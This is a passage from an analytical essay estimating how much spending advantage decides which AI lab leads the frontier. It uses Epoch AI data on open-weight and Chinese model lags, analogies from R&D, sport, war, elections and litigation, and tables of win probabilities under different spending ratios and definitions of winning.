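Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better on the index than they are. Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to limit the effect of results that developers select themselves.

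Trailing AI developers stay close to the leaders. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. At Gan's fitted sensitivity, a lab seven months behind a single rival would still have a 37% chance of winning the commercial prize.

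No Chinese model led the index in that time, however. GPT-4 and the 17 leaders that followed it all came from American companies. If these were 18 independent contests, the American side's chance of winning each would be at least 85%, at 95% confidence. That would imply an r of at least 1.1 if American labs together outspent Chinese labs five to one, or at least 0.7 if the ratio was ten to one. The contests were not independent, because each lab builds on its last model, so these minimums are too high. The calculation also treats advantages in talent and access to chips as if spending had produced them.

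A competitor that falls behind may stay in the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that lags in a risky technology may wait to use it until it has caught up with the leader. If followers can catch up, a lasting winner is less likely, which lowers the exponent on spending for the most important prize, even if money reliably buys the best model in a given quarter.

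### Why AI data can't give a clean estimate

The obvious test is to compare each developer's spending with its rank, but large companies such as Google report research spending for the whole business, not for each model, and spending on data centres also pays for serving customers. Epoch AI lists individual models' training compute and scores, with a confidence rating. Training compute leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data, so it would be a noisy substitute for a budget and would bias estimates of r towards zero.

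Even perfect figures would cover very few firms. With four developers, chance alone would rank them in exact order of their budgets one time in 24. Such a ranking would show that money helps but not how much.

More releases don't solve this. Suppose researchers knew the budgets behind all 18 leading models, and one lab typically spent about 65% more than its closest rival. Treating each lead as a separate contest between two labs would give a standard error of about 0.94 on r and a 95% interval nearly four units wide. That is wide enough to include both a lottery and a contest as decisive as a Second World War battle.

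Leading labs' budgets also tend to rise together. If two labs spend 2 and 1 this year and 4 and 2 next year, the ratio hasn't changed, so comparing each lab with itself over time can't help estimate r. When the ratio does change, the race itself is often the cause. Investors back a lab that has just released a strong model, which biases estimates of r upwards, while a lab that has fallen behind may spend more to catch up, which biases them downwards.

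An instrument would have to change a lab's compute for reasons unrelated to its chances of success. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud providers often give selected firms a special price, citing OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Such deals change how much compute a lab can afford, but providers presumably choose partners they expect to do well. A sudden chip shortage that hit some labs harder than others would be a better instrument, although one shortage would affect only a few contests.

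### An illustrative prior

A prior is the range of values that seems plausible before there is direct evidence. The numbers below are illustrative and are calculated from the five domains' ranges for a single contest between established rivals. The weights are judgements that no source has tested. The middle of each range is the square root of the product of its low and high ends, which suits quantities that vary by multiples.

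| Domain | Range of r | Middle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Football | 0.4 to 0.95 | 0.62 | 25% |
| War (troops) | 0.45 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Elections | 0.5 to 1 | 0.71 | 10% |
| Litigation | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.22 | 5% |

The weighted average is 0.57. Corrections for bias often change an estimate by a factor of two or three within a single domain, so a value borrowed from other domains should be at least that uncertain. Dividing and multiplying the average by 2.5 gives a range of about 0.23 to 1.4.

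| Assumption | r | Chance at 2:1 spending | Chance at 5:1 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights above | 0.57 | 60% | 71% |
| R&D only | 0.55 | 59% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 0.54 | 59% | 70% |
| Elections only | 0.71 | 62% | 76% |
| Litigation only | 0.22 | 54% | 59% |
| Low end of the range | 0.23 | 54% | 59% |
| High end of the range | 1.4 | 73% | 90% |

How the domains are weighted makes little difference unless litigation gets most of the weight. Even with all the weight on elections, a 2:1 spending advantage would put the chance of winning just two percentage points above the baseline.

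These chances are for contests between two rivals. In a race among three labs, one that spends twice as much as each of the others wins 43% of the time at r = 0.57, compared with 33% if all three spend the same. If it spends five times as much, it wins 56% of the time.

The definition of winning matters more than the weights. The next table keeps r at 0.57 for a single contest between two labs and varies only the definition of winning.

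| What counts as winning | Chance at 2:1 spending | Chance at 5:1 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in one quarter | 60% | 71% |
| Best model in most of nine quarters | 73% | 92% |
| Largest revenue | 74% | 92% |
| First to four breakthroughs, all kept secret | 71% | 89% |
| First to four breakthroughs, each shared at once | 60% | 71% |

This calculation assumes the nine quarters are independent. If the same lab led every quarter, the chances would return to 60% and 71%. The revenue row assumes that the expected share of revenue follows the same exponent, and that other factors move a lab's share by a standard deviation of 15 points. At 2:1, the richer lab's expected share is 60%, and it has a 74% chance of earning more than half of the revenue.

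The last two rows show how much leaks matter, and the four-month lag of open-weight models puts AI somewhere between them.

In a race to four secret breakthroughs, the uncertainty about r gives the lab with twice the money a 59% to 90% chance of winning. Someone who thinks no domain is similar enough to AI development could instead let r for a single contest range from 0.1 to 5. The geometric midpoint, 0.71, gives a 62% chance at 2:1 spending, close to the baseline, but the full range runs from 52% to 97%.
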